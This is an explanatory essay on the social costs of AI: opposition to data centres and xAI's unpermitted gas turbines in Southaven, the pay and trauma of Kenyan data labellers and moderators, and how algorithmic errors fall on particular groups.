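The available evidence suggests that poorer areas resist data centres more often than richer ones. This makes it less likely that the racial gap in hearings arises because disadvantaged communities object less, although the evidence concerns income, not race. Holtzman (2026), in *Data Center Blocking Ain’t Class Warfare*, matched 1,479 operating, proposed and cancelled data centres to their census tracts. Merchant (2026), in *Working-class areas resist data centers 5x more than wealthy ones*, gives the exact figures. In the poorest quarter of these tracts, 19.0 percent of the data centres met resistance, compared with 3.8 percent in the richest quarter. The poorest quarter includes tracts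 with median incomes of up to $72,000, so many of its tracts are not poor by national standards.

Holtzman calls his study "non-rigorous", and the fivefold gap it reports between income groups is probably too large. He found resistance to 3.8 percent of data centres in the richest of the four groups and at most 19.0 percent in the others, so the groups cannot average much more than 15 percent. Resistance was higher among both live proposals (16.5 percent) and cancelled or suspended ones (58.5 percent), so the comparison must also include data centres that already operate. These stand in richer tracts than proposed ones (median income $105,000, against $89,000), and many probably opened before data centres were controversial, when rich neighbourhoods may have had less reason to object. The study is still evidence against the common claim that opponents are mostly comfortable homeowners.

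Holtzman also found that 27 percent of the projects that met resistance were later cancelled or suspended, far below the 66 percent that Zoned Out reports for projects with a hearing. The two data sets probably cover different kinds of project, which is another reason not to treat 66 percent as the normal success rate of people who turn up and object.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided the air permit process for dozens of gas turbines that it described as temporary. It first did this in Memphis, Tennessee, where it opened the Colossus 1 data centre in 2024 and powered it partly with turbines. In spring 2025, campaigners' aerial photographs showed 35 turbines there, none with an air permit. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood nearby, opposed the turbines, and in July 2025 the county health department granted a permit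 for 15.

That same month, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned a gas plant across the state line in Southaven to power its next data centre, Colossus 2. Four days later the regulator replied in two paragraphs that the plant's turbines needed no permit, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The regulator classed each turbine as "mobile" because it would stay on a trailer, and as "temporary" because it would be there for less than 12 months. The NAACP says each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*, 2026).

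The NAACP counted 18 turbines at the plant by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) puts the number at 69 in October. The regulator has let some of the "temporary" turbines run five months past their original limit because the permanent ones are late.

Southaven residents got a hearing in February 2026 (Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*), but it concerned the permanent turbines, and the temporary ones were already running. Regulators approved the permanent turbines in March despite a widespread outcry (Hardiman, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*). The company expects these to emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP estimates that the 33 temporary turbines could emit about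 2,500 tons, and says that only the 14 smallest have appropriate controls for these gases.

In January 2026 the EPA ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice, a legal nonprofit that represents the NAACP, says thermal footage showed unpermitted turbines operating in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

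The NAACP sued in April over the 27 turbines it had documented by then, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce the law in court. It wants the judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The NAACP notes in its complaint that about 39 percent of Southaven's residents and more than half of neighbouring Horn Lake's are Black, but unlike the Houston plaintiffs in 1979, it doesn't have to prove discrimination. Some Southaven residents have filed a separate class action over noise, the Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports.

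In June the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed, making the national-security argument in the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). xAI made other arguments in its own motion to dismiss, including that the NAACP had no standing to sue (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). The government's motion relies on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Stanley describes xAI's Grok as one of only three models suitable for critical operations on classified networks, and credits it with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours in a recent operation. He says a shortage of energy or computing power would severely affect many of the Pentagon's tools.

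Grok's military role may well be important, but the passages the motion quotes do not show how much of the Southaven power that role requires. If the share is small, xAI could switch off many turbines and still supply the Pentagon. The Justice Department also argued that the court should not weigh its reasons, because the government's right to join a citizen's lawsuit includes the right to end it. In July it added that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). The lawsuit is about missing permits, which Zeldin's agency had called for in January.

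Judge Debra Brown refused both requests to dismiss the case in October. On the 19th she let the government join the case but rejected its request to dismiss it, writing that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. On the 30th she rejected xAI's request, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). At this stage a judge generally assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so these rulings settle points of law and the pollution claims remain unproven.

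| Claim | Who makes it | Status after the October rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary turbines have no air permits | NAACP | The state agrees, but says they need none |
| The turbines are exempt as "mobile sources" | xAI and the state regulator | Judge rejected it |
| Citizen lawsuits under the Act are unconstitutional | xAI | Judge rejected it |
| The government can end the lawsuit | Justice Department | Judge rejected it |
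| The first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year | NAACP | Allegation |
| The pollution endangers neighbours' health | NAACP | Allegation |
| Stopping the turbines would harm national security | Justice Department | Assertion that the department asked the judge not to review |

The case matters outside Mississippi because nearly every major federal environmental law allows similar lawsuits, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes. If the government could end these lawsuits at will, residents would lose their main way to enforce the laws when regulators do nothing. The rulings preserve that option for now, though other courts may disagree. Lawsuits are also slow, and by the October rulings, Southaven's neighbours had lived beside the turbines for more than a year.

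### When one community refuses

In 1982 North Carolina put its PCB landfill in Warren County after Chatham County refused to sell its land. Something similar nearly happened in Colleton County, South Carolina, after a majority-white county in Georgia blocked a data centre in 2025. The developer, Eagle Rock Partners, then proposed one like it in Colleton, where the share of Black residents is nearly twice as high. Mahoney (2026), in *Residents Stopped a Data Center*, describes an 800-acre project near Black churches and homes.

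Many residents learned of the proposed data centre only a week before their first meeting, in December 2025. One pastor whose church stood within sight of the land had heard nothing until an activist called. The developer needed a special exception because the zoning did not allow data centres there. In January residents sued the county over its plan to change the rules, and they filled county meetings for nine months. In October 2026 the county settled and agreed to ban data centres across most of the ACE Basin, an ecologically sensitive area that includes the site.

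The sequence of events does not prove that the developer chose Colleton because of race. The developer could have been looking for cheap land, power and a willing county government. Residents still faced a greater risk because people elsewhere had successfully refused, and without the lawsuit they might well have ended up with the data centre. They won only part of what they wanted, because the settlement does not stop a $5 billion gas plant that two power companies plan to build in the county, partly to serve data centres.

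Residents of Santiago, Chile, had more information to work with than people in Querétaro. Google stated in its environmental application that a second data centre would take up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, which gave residents a specific figure to contest. The environmental authority approved the application in 2020, but residents and the local government challenged the decision. In 2024 an environmental court told the authority to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer, and Google said it would start again with a design that used air cooling. Getting this result took residents four years, even with the local government's support.

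### Remedies and who can use them

New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020 is one of the strongest permit laws for communities that are already heavily burdened. It counts a neighbourhood as overburdened if at least 35 percent of households have low incomes, at least 40 percent of residents belong to a minority, or at least 40 percent of households have limited English. A company that wants to build certain kinds of facility there must study the area's existing pollution and health problems and hold a public hearing. The state must refuse a new facility that would add to a burden already heavier than elsewhere, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community.

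The law covers major sources of air pollution, so it could apply to a gas plant like the one in Southaven. A data centre that takes its power from the grid may not be covered, because data centres are not on the law's list and the pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. The law also depends on companies applying for permits, so a regulator that exempts "temporary" turbines from permitting, as Mississippi's did, would also exempt them from a cumulative-impact review. Closing such exemptions would probably help places like Southaven more than a better scoring method would.

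A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local people things such as jobs, money, or limits on noise and water use. It can secure protections the law does not require and compensate the people who live with the burden. But residents need something to trade, such as support in a close vote or an end to a lawsuit, and under by-right zoning they may have nothing the developer needs. The people who sign may also represent a whole town rather than the residents closest to the site, and people downwind in another county are unlikely to be part of the negotiations.

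Moratoria, temporary bans that give officials time to study the issue and write rules, are spreading quickly in places where residents can influence their council. In Massachusetts, Greenfield, Easthampton and Westfield have adopted them, while Shutesbury and Holyoke have banned data centres altogether (Cammalleri 2026, *Northampton data center moratorium*). Holyoke acted after weeks of opposition to a 20-megawatt project (Gelinas 2026, *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*). About half of Holyoke's residents are Hispanic and many are poor, so communities other than white suburbs can also use such restrictions.

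Ballot measures on data centres have mostly been held in whiter places. In November 2026, more than 40 jurisdictions let residents vote on data centres. Their populations averaged over 83 percent white and less than 5 percent Black, Mahoney reports. State law may explain part of this, because not every state lets citizens put a local question on the ballot. Whatever the reason, people in a neighbourhood like Mabery's have to persuade officials who have already said yes.

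Courts can help people who lack votes, but someone has to pay for the lawyers. One nonprofit, the Southern Environmental Law Center, represents the NAACP in Southaven, negotiated the settlement in Colleton, and is suing Stokes County, North Carolina, which rezoned about 1,845 acres for a data centre despite strong opposition (Darbro). Communities without such a group to represent them have far less chance of using the law. A legal right to a hearing makes the lawyers' job easier. In Lowell, Massachusetts, a judge paused a data centre's expansion because opponents might be able to show they had not had a full opportunity to speak, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*.

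Local bans also leave developers free to try the next county, as Eagle Rock Partners did. A statewide rule would prevent that within the state, but it would bind places that want a data centre. Heatmap reports that Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in 2026 and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay. Mills said the project had strong local support and would bring investment to the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. The town's wishes should count, but a town that has lost its mill is in a poor position to bargain over noise, water or tax.

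## The workers who label data and test models

Unlike the neighbours of a data centre, data workers sign a contract, usually with an outsourcing company that few users of AI products have heard of. Many are better off with the job than without it. Their consent makes it harder to judge whether their burdens are fair.

### The tasks

Labelling means attaching descriptions to data. A worker might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph so that a driving system can learn to recognise people. Raters choose between a chatbot's answers, and developers use those choices to train the chatbot. Moderators decide whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules, and the platform can use their decisions to train software to do the same. Testers write requests that a model should refuse, read its responses and record the failures. Some workers also write harmful passages, such as threats,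 because training a filter requires far more examples than a random sample of text would contain.

The hazards vary with the task. An image annotator told Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, that her brain felt "locked in a tiny container" by the end of a shift. In Kenya, Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos, then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers as the human labour behind AI sex bots. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eventually quit.

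### How a filter moves exposure from users to workers

The best-known case dates from 2021, when OpenAI, which released ChatGPT the following year, wanted software that could recognise violent and abusive text. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023) describes the method, which social media companies had already used. Developers give a program labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and it learns to detect them in new text. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023).

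The firm was Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has most of its workers in Nairobi. Its staff read and labelled graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. The lowest paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to the summary of the findings in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

Building a filter like this can prevent far more exposure than it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 workers read 50,000 violent passages between them, and the filter then spares 10 million users one such passage each. People read 50,000 passages instead of 10 million, a two-hundredfold drop, but each worker reads 1,250 instead of the one that each user would have read. Harm probably falls by less than reading does, because most people get over one ugly paragraph, while someone who reads hundreds a week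 may become ill. The Warren County landfill also collected a thinly spread hazard in one place.

Leaving the material up would burden other people who have little power. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a case against Meta, Facebook's owner, over the war in Tigray. In 2021, Facebook posts identified the chemistry professor Meareg Amare as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son and the other petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified such posts. Somebody has to review posts like these whether or not the petitioners prove their claim, and the moderators' complaints are mostly about the terms of that work.

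### How price, risk and liability move down the chain

AI companies seldom employ their data workers directly. They contract with outsourcing firms, which may hire staff or pass the work to another contractor. A map by a Swiss nonprofit and the African Content Moderators Union traces data from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. The data then goes to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

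Three Sama employees said they earned $2 an hour, far below the $12 that business partners had proposed, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. If both figures are right, the workers received a sixth of the proposed rate. Sama also had to pay for managers, offices, computers and any counselling, so the rest was not all profit, but outsiders can't tell how much was without seeing the firm's accounts.

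Workers further down the contracting chain bear more of the risk. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta ended a large contract with Sama in April 2026, and that Sama then announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi. That was about a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce. Most of the workers laid off were training AI, according to HapaKenya (2026).

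Sama's contracts make this easy. Fairwork found that they now last as long as the client's project, an improvement on the short rolling contracts of 2023. But Sama offers no permanent jobs, even after several years, and pays no severance when a fixed-term contract runs out. Between contracts it "benches" workers, who wait without wages or benefits in case it rehires them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* adds that benched workers remain on call, which makes it hard to take another job.

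Outsourcing is meant to leave liability with the contractor. When moderators sued Meta, its lawyers argued that the company did not employ them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company.

### Pay

Former workers on ChatGPT in Kenya reported earning between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, according to The EastAfrican's *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs*. Sama's ordinary pay was similar, averaging $301 a month including benefits for entry-level data work, about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage, according to *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021). TikTok moderators in Nairobi typically earn just under $400 a month from the French outsourcing company Teleperformance, according to an openDemocracy investigation republished by ZAM. That is 30 percent below Kenya's average salary.

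*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America with the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum.

| Work | Reported pay | Rough hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling violent text for OpenAI, lowest paid | $1.32–$1.44 an hour after tax | $1.32–$1.44 | BigDATAwire |
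| Entry-level data work at Sama, 2020 | $301 a month with benefits | $1.50 | Atkin and colleagues |
| Lowest salary at Sama in Kenya, from August 2025 | $238 a month | $1.20 | Fairwork |
| Moderating TikTok in Nairobi | Just under $400 a month | $1.90 | ZAM |
| Data work in the United States, median | $15 an hour | $15 | Communications Workers of America |

(The hourly rates for monthly salaries assume 22 nine-hour shifts at Sama and a working week of 45 to 48 hours at Teleperformance.)

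Sama therefore paid roughly the same for ordinary labelling as for the OpenAI work, whose wages shocked readers abroad. Workers who read descriptions of torture do not seem to have earned much extra for it.

Some reported pay figures are unreliable. Drawing on court records, Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that Kenyan moderators earned about 283 shillings ($2.20) an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in other countries. The article also says workers allege pay of about 21,000 shillings a month. At 283 shillings an hour, that would cover only about 74 hours of work, so at least one of the two figures cannot describe basic full-time pay.

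Better-paid workers can still be financially insecure. In the US survey, 86 percent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. A worker with the median 29 paid hours a week and another eight hours of unpaid waiting would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

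### Mental health

The most serious evidence of injury comes from a lawsuit. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama and diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including PTSD, anxiety and depression. Their lawyers filed his reports in December 2024 (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). Odongo reports that 81 percent of those Kanyanya evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

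These people were seeking damages, and the worst affected may have been the most likely to join the case, so the 81 percent figure can't be applied to moderators in general. But this selection can explain only part of the high rate. HapaKenya reports that just over 250 Facebook moderators were laid off in 2023. If the people Kanyanya diagnosed all came from that group, about half of the group was ill even if everyone else in it was healthy.

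The cause is less certain than the rate. Kanyanya blamed the content, but these workers had also lost their jobs, and some were migrants far from home. A comparison with laid-off Sama workers who had labelled only harmless images would have helped separate the effect of the content from these other factors.

ZAM cites a study of 160 moderators at an unnamed international company, where just over a quarter showed moderate to severe distress from what they viewed. If the moderators still worked there, this sample may instead understate the harm, because the people who coped worst may already have left. The measures also differ, since distress is not the same as a PTSD diagnosis.

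Working conditions probably add to the harm. Odongo reports that moderators at first had 70 seconds to judge each item and later 50, a pace of 576 items in eight hours without a break. Confidentiality agreements discouraged them from telling their families, or even therapists, what they had seen. Six current or former Teleperformance moderators told openDemocracy that their supervisors learned what they had said in counselling and mocked them for it. The company rejects this and says its wellness programme puts staff welfare first.

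### How researchers find workers

Researchers usually need an employer's help to draw a fair sample of its staff. Sama agreed to Fairwork's 2025 assessment but refused access to its sites and did not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork recruited 32 people through unions, worker organisations, other contacts and social media. People with complaints are more likely to volunteer, so the interviews are good evidence that a problem exists but don't reliably show how common it is. Sama is in a weak position to object that the sample is unrepresentative, because it did not approve a survey of all its staff.

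Fairwork gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence, and it could not confirm seven of the 24 changes Sama had promised, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork also credited Sama with improvements, including higher minimum pay and payment for compulsory meetings.

The US survey has a similar weakness, since one of the groups behind it is a union that organises technology workers. The survey's summary calls poor conditions "widespread" in American data work, but 160 responses to a survey of this kind cannot establish that.

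The Data Workers' Inquiry supports 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany who choose their own questions and research their own workplaces with colleagues. It does not attempt a representative sample. It puts recognition into practice by letting the workers decide what counts as a problem. Their subjects include some that an outsider might never think to ask about, such as how receiving Amazon gift cards instead of money affects Latin American workers.

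### Better than the alternatives

The research in favour of these jobs is better designed than most of the research against them. Atkin and colleagues randomly divided 1,115 applicants to Sama's training programme in Nairobi into three groups. One group received ten days of training and a referral for a job at Sama, another received only the training, and the third received neither.

About two and a half years later, the people with a job referral were earning 37 percent more than those who had received nothing, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Only about half of them had ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large. The earnings gain was 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Life satisfaction also rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Training alone brought no clear gain in earnings, so the benefit came from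 the job. People who had since left Sama were also earning more, so the benefit partly outlasted the job.

Sama was a partner in the trial, but random assignment makes a result like this hard to bias. The bigger limitation is that the work was mostly image tagging and similar tasks, so the trial doesn't show how reading descriptions of child abuse affects workers. It also measured life satisfaction, not trauma.

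Kenya has good reason to want more of these jobs. Outsourcing employs about 35,000 people there and could employ 100,000 within three or four years, according to a forecast in Citizen Digital's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?*. Outsource Accelerator reports that Sama says the workers it laid off in 2026 had living wages, full benefits, medical cover and on-site counselling. Fairwork confirmed that pay was above the legal minimum but did not confirm that it was a living wage, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants.

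The American survey, though highly critical of the industry, also found that data workers value the work's flexibility and accessibility. Someone who is ill or cares for a relative may be unable to keep fixed hours, so data work may be their best option even without health insurance.

### Why a better job can still be unfair

A job can improve a worker's life and still have unfair terms, because the worker may get too small a share of the gains. Suppose a client will pay $12 an hour, the outsourcing firm has other costs of $5, and the worker's next best option is worth $1. That leaves $6 for the firm and the worker to divide. The worker gets a twelfth of it at a wage of $1.50 and half at a wage of $4. A trial like the one in Nairobi would find a benefit at either wage, so it cannot show which is fair. The split depends on bargaining power, and a manager with many unemployed applicants has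 most of it.

Consent also requires knowing what the job is. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) reports that James Oyange, a former moderator, thought he was joining a call centre. openDemocracy saw letters in which Teleperformance offered a person a customer service job and then transferred them to content moderation. By then the worker needed the money and felt unable to quit. Ten other current or former moderators said they had worked there without valid permits despite asking for them, and two Nigerian workers were reportedly told they could not visit home because of their immigration status. Teleperformance says it briefs all applicants clearly, follows immigration rules, and has an application pending or approved for every foreign employee.

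The serious objection to demanding better terms is that clients can take the work elsewhere. Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after Kenyan moderators sued, according to *Kenya*, an analysis by SOMO, a group that investigates multinationals. Better standards do not help a worker who loses a decent but unfair job because of them. That risk is a good reason for caution about measures that would make one country much more expensive than its neighbours, but a poor reason to reject measures that cost little, such as describing the job honestly, letting moderators speak freely to a therapist, and keeping complaints out of decisions about contract renewal. Clients could also write the same standards into their contracts in every country, as Fairwork asks them to do in its new certification scheme, so that they could not avoid the cost by moving the work.

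### Courts, parliament and unions in Kenya

In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi over his working conditions. Sama stopped doing content moderation in early 2023 and dismissed its moderators, who brought a second case over the dismissals. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the firm taking over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama (summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that workers could sue Meta there.

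Such rulings can depend heavily on whether a company has a local office. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court took jurisdiction over Meta because Facebook had a review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Sama closed that operation three months later. A company that moves its moderation elsewhere may therefore avoid later lawsuits as well as the higher cost.

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that 30 former moderators filed new claims in August 2026 totalling 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million. Odongo attributes the same sum to almost 190 people. Thirty looks more likely, since that works out at 120 million shillings each, close to the 140 million each that migrant moderators had demanded in the earlier case (The Citizen, *PTSD, depression and anxiety*). So far the reported victories have concerned whether the cases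 can go ahead. In November 2026, four and a half years after Motaung sued, the Oversight Lab, a rights group that works with these workers, was still calling for compensation (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

Kenya's Parliament may limit whom workers can sue. Two months after the 2024 appeal ruling, the government proposed a bill that would make outsourcing firms responsible for any claim an employee raises about their contract. TechCabal presents this as a possible gain for workers, because the firm could no longer avoid blame by saying that someone else benefited from their work. SOMO sees it as protecting clients, since workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. A clear defendant is of little use to workers if it has far less money than the company that set the terms. President Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting, "nobody will take you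 to court again on any matter." Meta denies having lobbied for the bill. Challenges to it had failed by the time of openDemocracy's 2026 investigation, which described the legislation as still going through.

Workers have organised. In May 2023 more than 150 content moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union. Richard Mathenge, a former Sama team leader and one of the union's founders, tells the story in *Data Workers Organizing*. The Data Labelers Association, where Asia is now secretary general, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. A Kenyan court has since ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

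Workers on short contracts find it hard to use their right to organise. Sama now has a written policy of respecting union membership, but the company recognises no independent workers' body, and workers told Fairwork they were afraid they would lose their jobs if they organised.

### AI feedback and expert raters

Developers no longer need a person to judge every answer. In one common method, they write a set of principles and have one model produce two answers to a request. A second model picks the answer that fits the principles better. Developers then train the first model on those choices, as they would on human ratings. Anthropic published an early version in 2022 under the name "constitutional AI". People still write the principles and check samples of the results, but software can compare most of the answers.

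Moderation has also become more automated. TikTok says it used automated technology to detect and remove 99.3 percent of the 12 million videos it took down across sub-Saharan Africa in the last quarter of 2025. The remaining 0.7 percent is about 84,000 videos, and human moderators also watch some videos that they decide to leave up.

Automation reduces the number of people who have to see such material, but it may not help those who remain. If software takes over 90 percent of a moderation queue and the company cuts its moderators by 90 percent, each remaining moderator watches as many videos as before, and a larger share of those videos are difficult cases that the software could not decide. Whether the job gets easier depends on staffing and time limits, which the company controls.

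For other workers, the burden shifts from injury to unemployment. In March 2024 the labelling platform Remotasks shut down the accounts of thousands of workers in African countries, according to research by Mophat Okinyi for the Data Workers' Inquiry. In the American survey, 52 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own. These figures reflect workers' beliefs rather than measured job losses, and Sama attributed its 2026 layoffs to the lost contract, not to automation.

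The remaining human work increasingly needs expertise. It takes a doctor to notice that a treatment plan is dangerous, for example, so developers hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems and grade the answers. These experts can usually earn a living elsewhere, so they are better able to refuse bad terms. Few of the people who labelled violent text in Nairobi could move into this expert work without years of further education.

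## How algorithmic errors concentrate on particular groups

Data workers produce labels for systems that help decide who gets a flat, extra medical care or a visit from the police. All such systems make mistakes, and these mistakes harm some groups far more than others.

### Equal error rates and unequal burdens

In the earlier benefits example, equally accurate software burdened one group eight times as heavily as everyone else, because more of its members claimed benefits and they recovered less of what they lost. The gap grows if each error also does that group more harm. Suppose landlords use software to screen tenants, and it wrongly rejects 2 percent of applicants from each of two equally large groups. More people in one group rent, so the software screens more of them. They have less in savings, so a rejection more often means weeks in a motel. Fewer of them find out why the landlord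 refused them, and correcting the error doesn't get them the flat if it has already gone to someone else. The numbers in both examples are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened in a year | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Share wrongly rejected | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Cost of an uncorrected error | $1,000 | $400 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors not corrected in time | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
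| Total burden | $540,000 | $40,000 | 13.5 |

The ratios multiply, so three moderate gaps produce a very large one. In practice the error rates usually differ too, mainly because of sparse data, a poor proxy for what the system is supposed to measure, or different base rates.

### Thin data

Models learn to tell people apart by training on examples, and they do this badly for groups that rarely appear in those examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an extreme case in which a face recognition system is trained on pictures of only one Black person. The system would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would then confuse other Black people with that individual.

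The best evidence that data matter is a 2011 comparison that the Federation cites. Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, and algorithms from East Asia did the reverse. If some faces were simply harder to recognise, both kinds of algorithm should have done worse on the same group.

Adding pictures of underrepresented groups to the training data helps reduce these errors but does not eliminate them. One research dataset had equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but analysts later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. Some experiments have also found accuracy gaps between men and women, and between races, even when the systems were trained on balanced data.

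### A bad stand-in for the thing wanted

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the model to predict something easier to record. The classic case is a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing time and help with appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost.

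In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 less a year, partly because they had worse access to it, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

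If the hospital had enrolled patients by illness, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Using existing technology, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which removed 84 percent of the bias by their measure. Checking how accurately the program predicted cost would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was choosing cost as the thing to predict.

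### Different base rates

The third cause is that some measures of fairness conflict when predictions are imperfect and groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property the system looks for. This conflict would remain even with plentiful data and a perfect definition of the target.

Alexandra Chouldechova set out the arithmetic in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both. Both claims can be true, because:

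False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the property. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system flags.

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a system with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

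| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People without the property | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of real cases in each, but an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. The system could lower the first group's 30 percent rate of wrongful flags by flagging fewer of its members, but it would then miss more of that group's real cases. Flag reliability and both error rates can all be equal across the groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the system predicts perfectly.

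Someone therefore has to choose which measure to equalise. An official with a limited number of investigators will care most about the PPV, while an innocent person will care most about the false positive rate. The base rate may also be unreliable. If police search one group more, they find more offences in it, and its recorded base rate rises even if the groups behave identically.

### Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

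In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring cases were not told the reason for the score. A small mistake could force a family to repay a whole year's benefits. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

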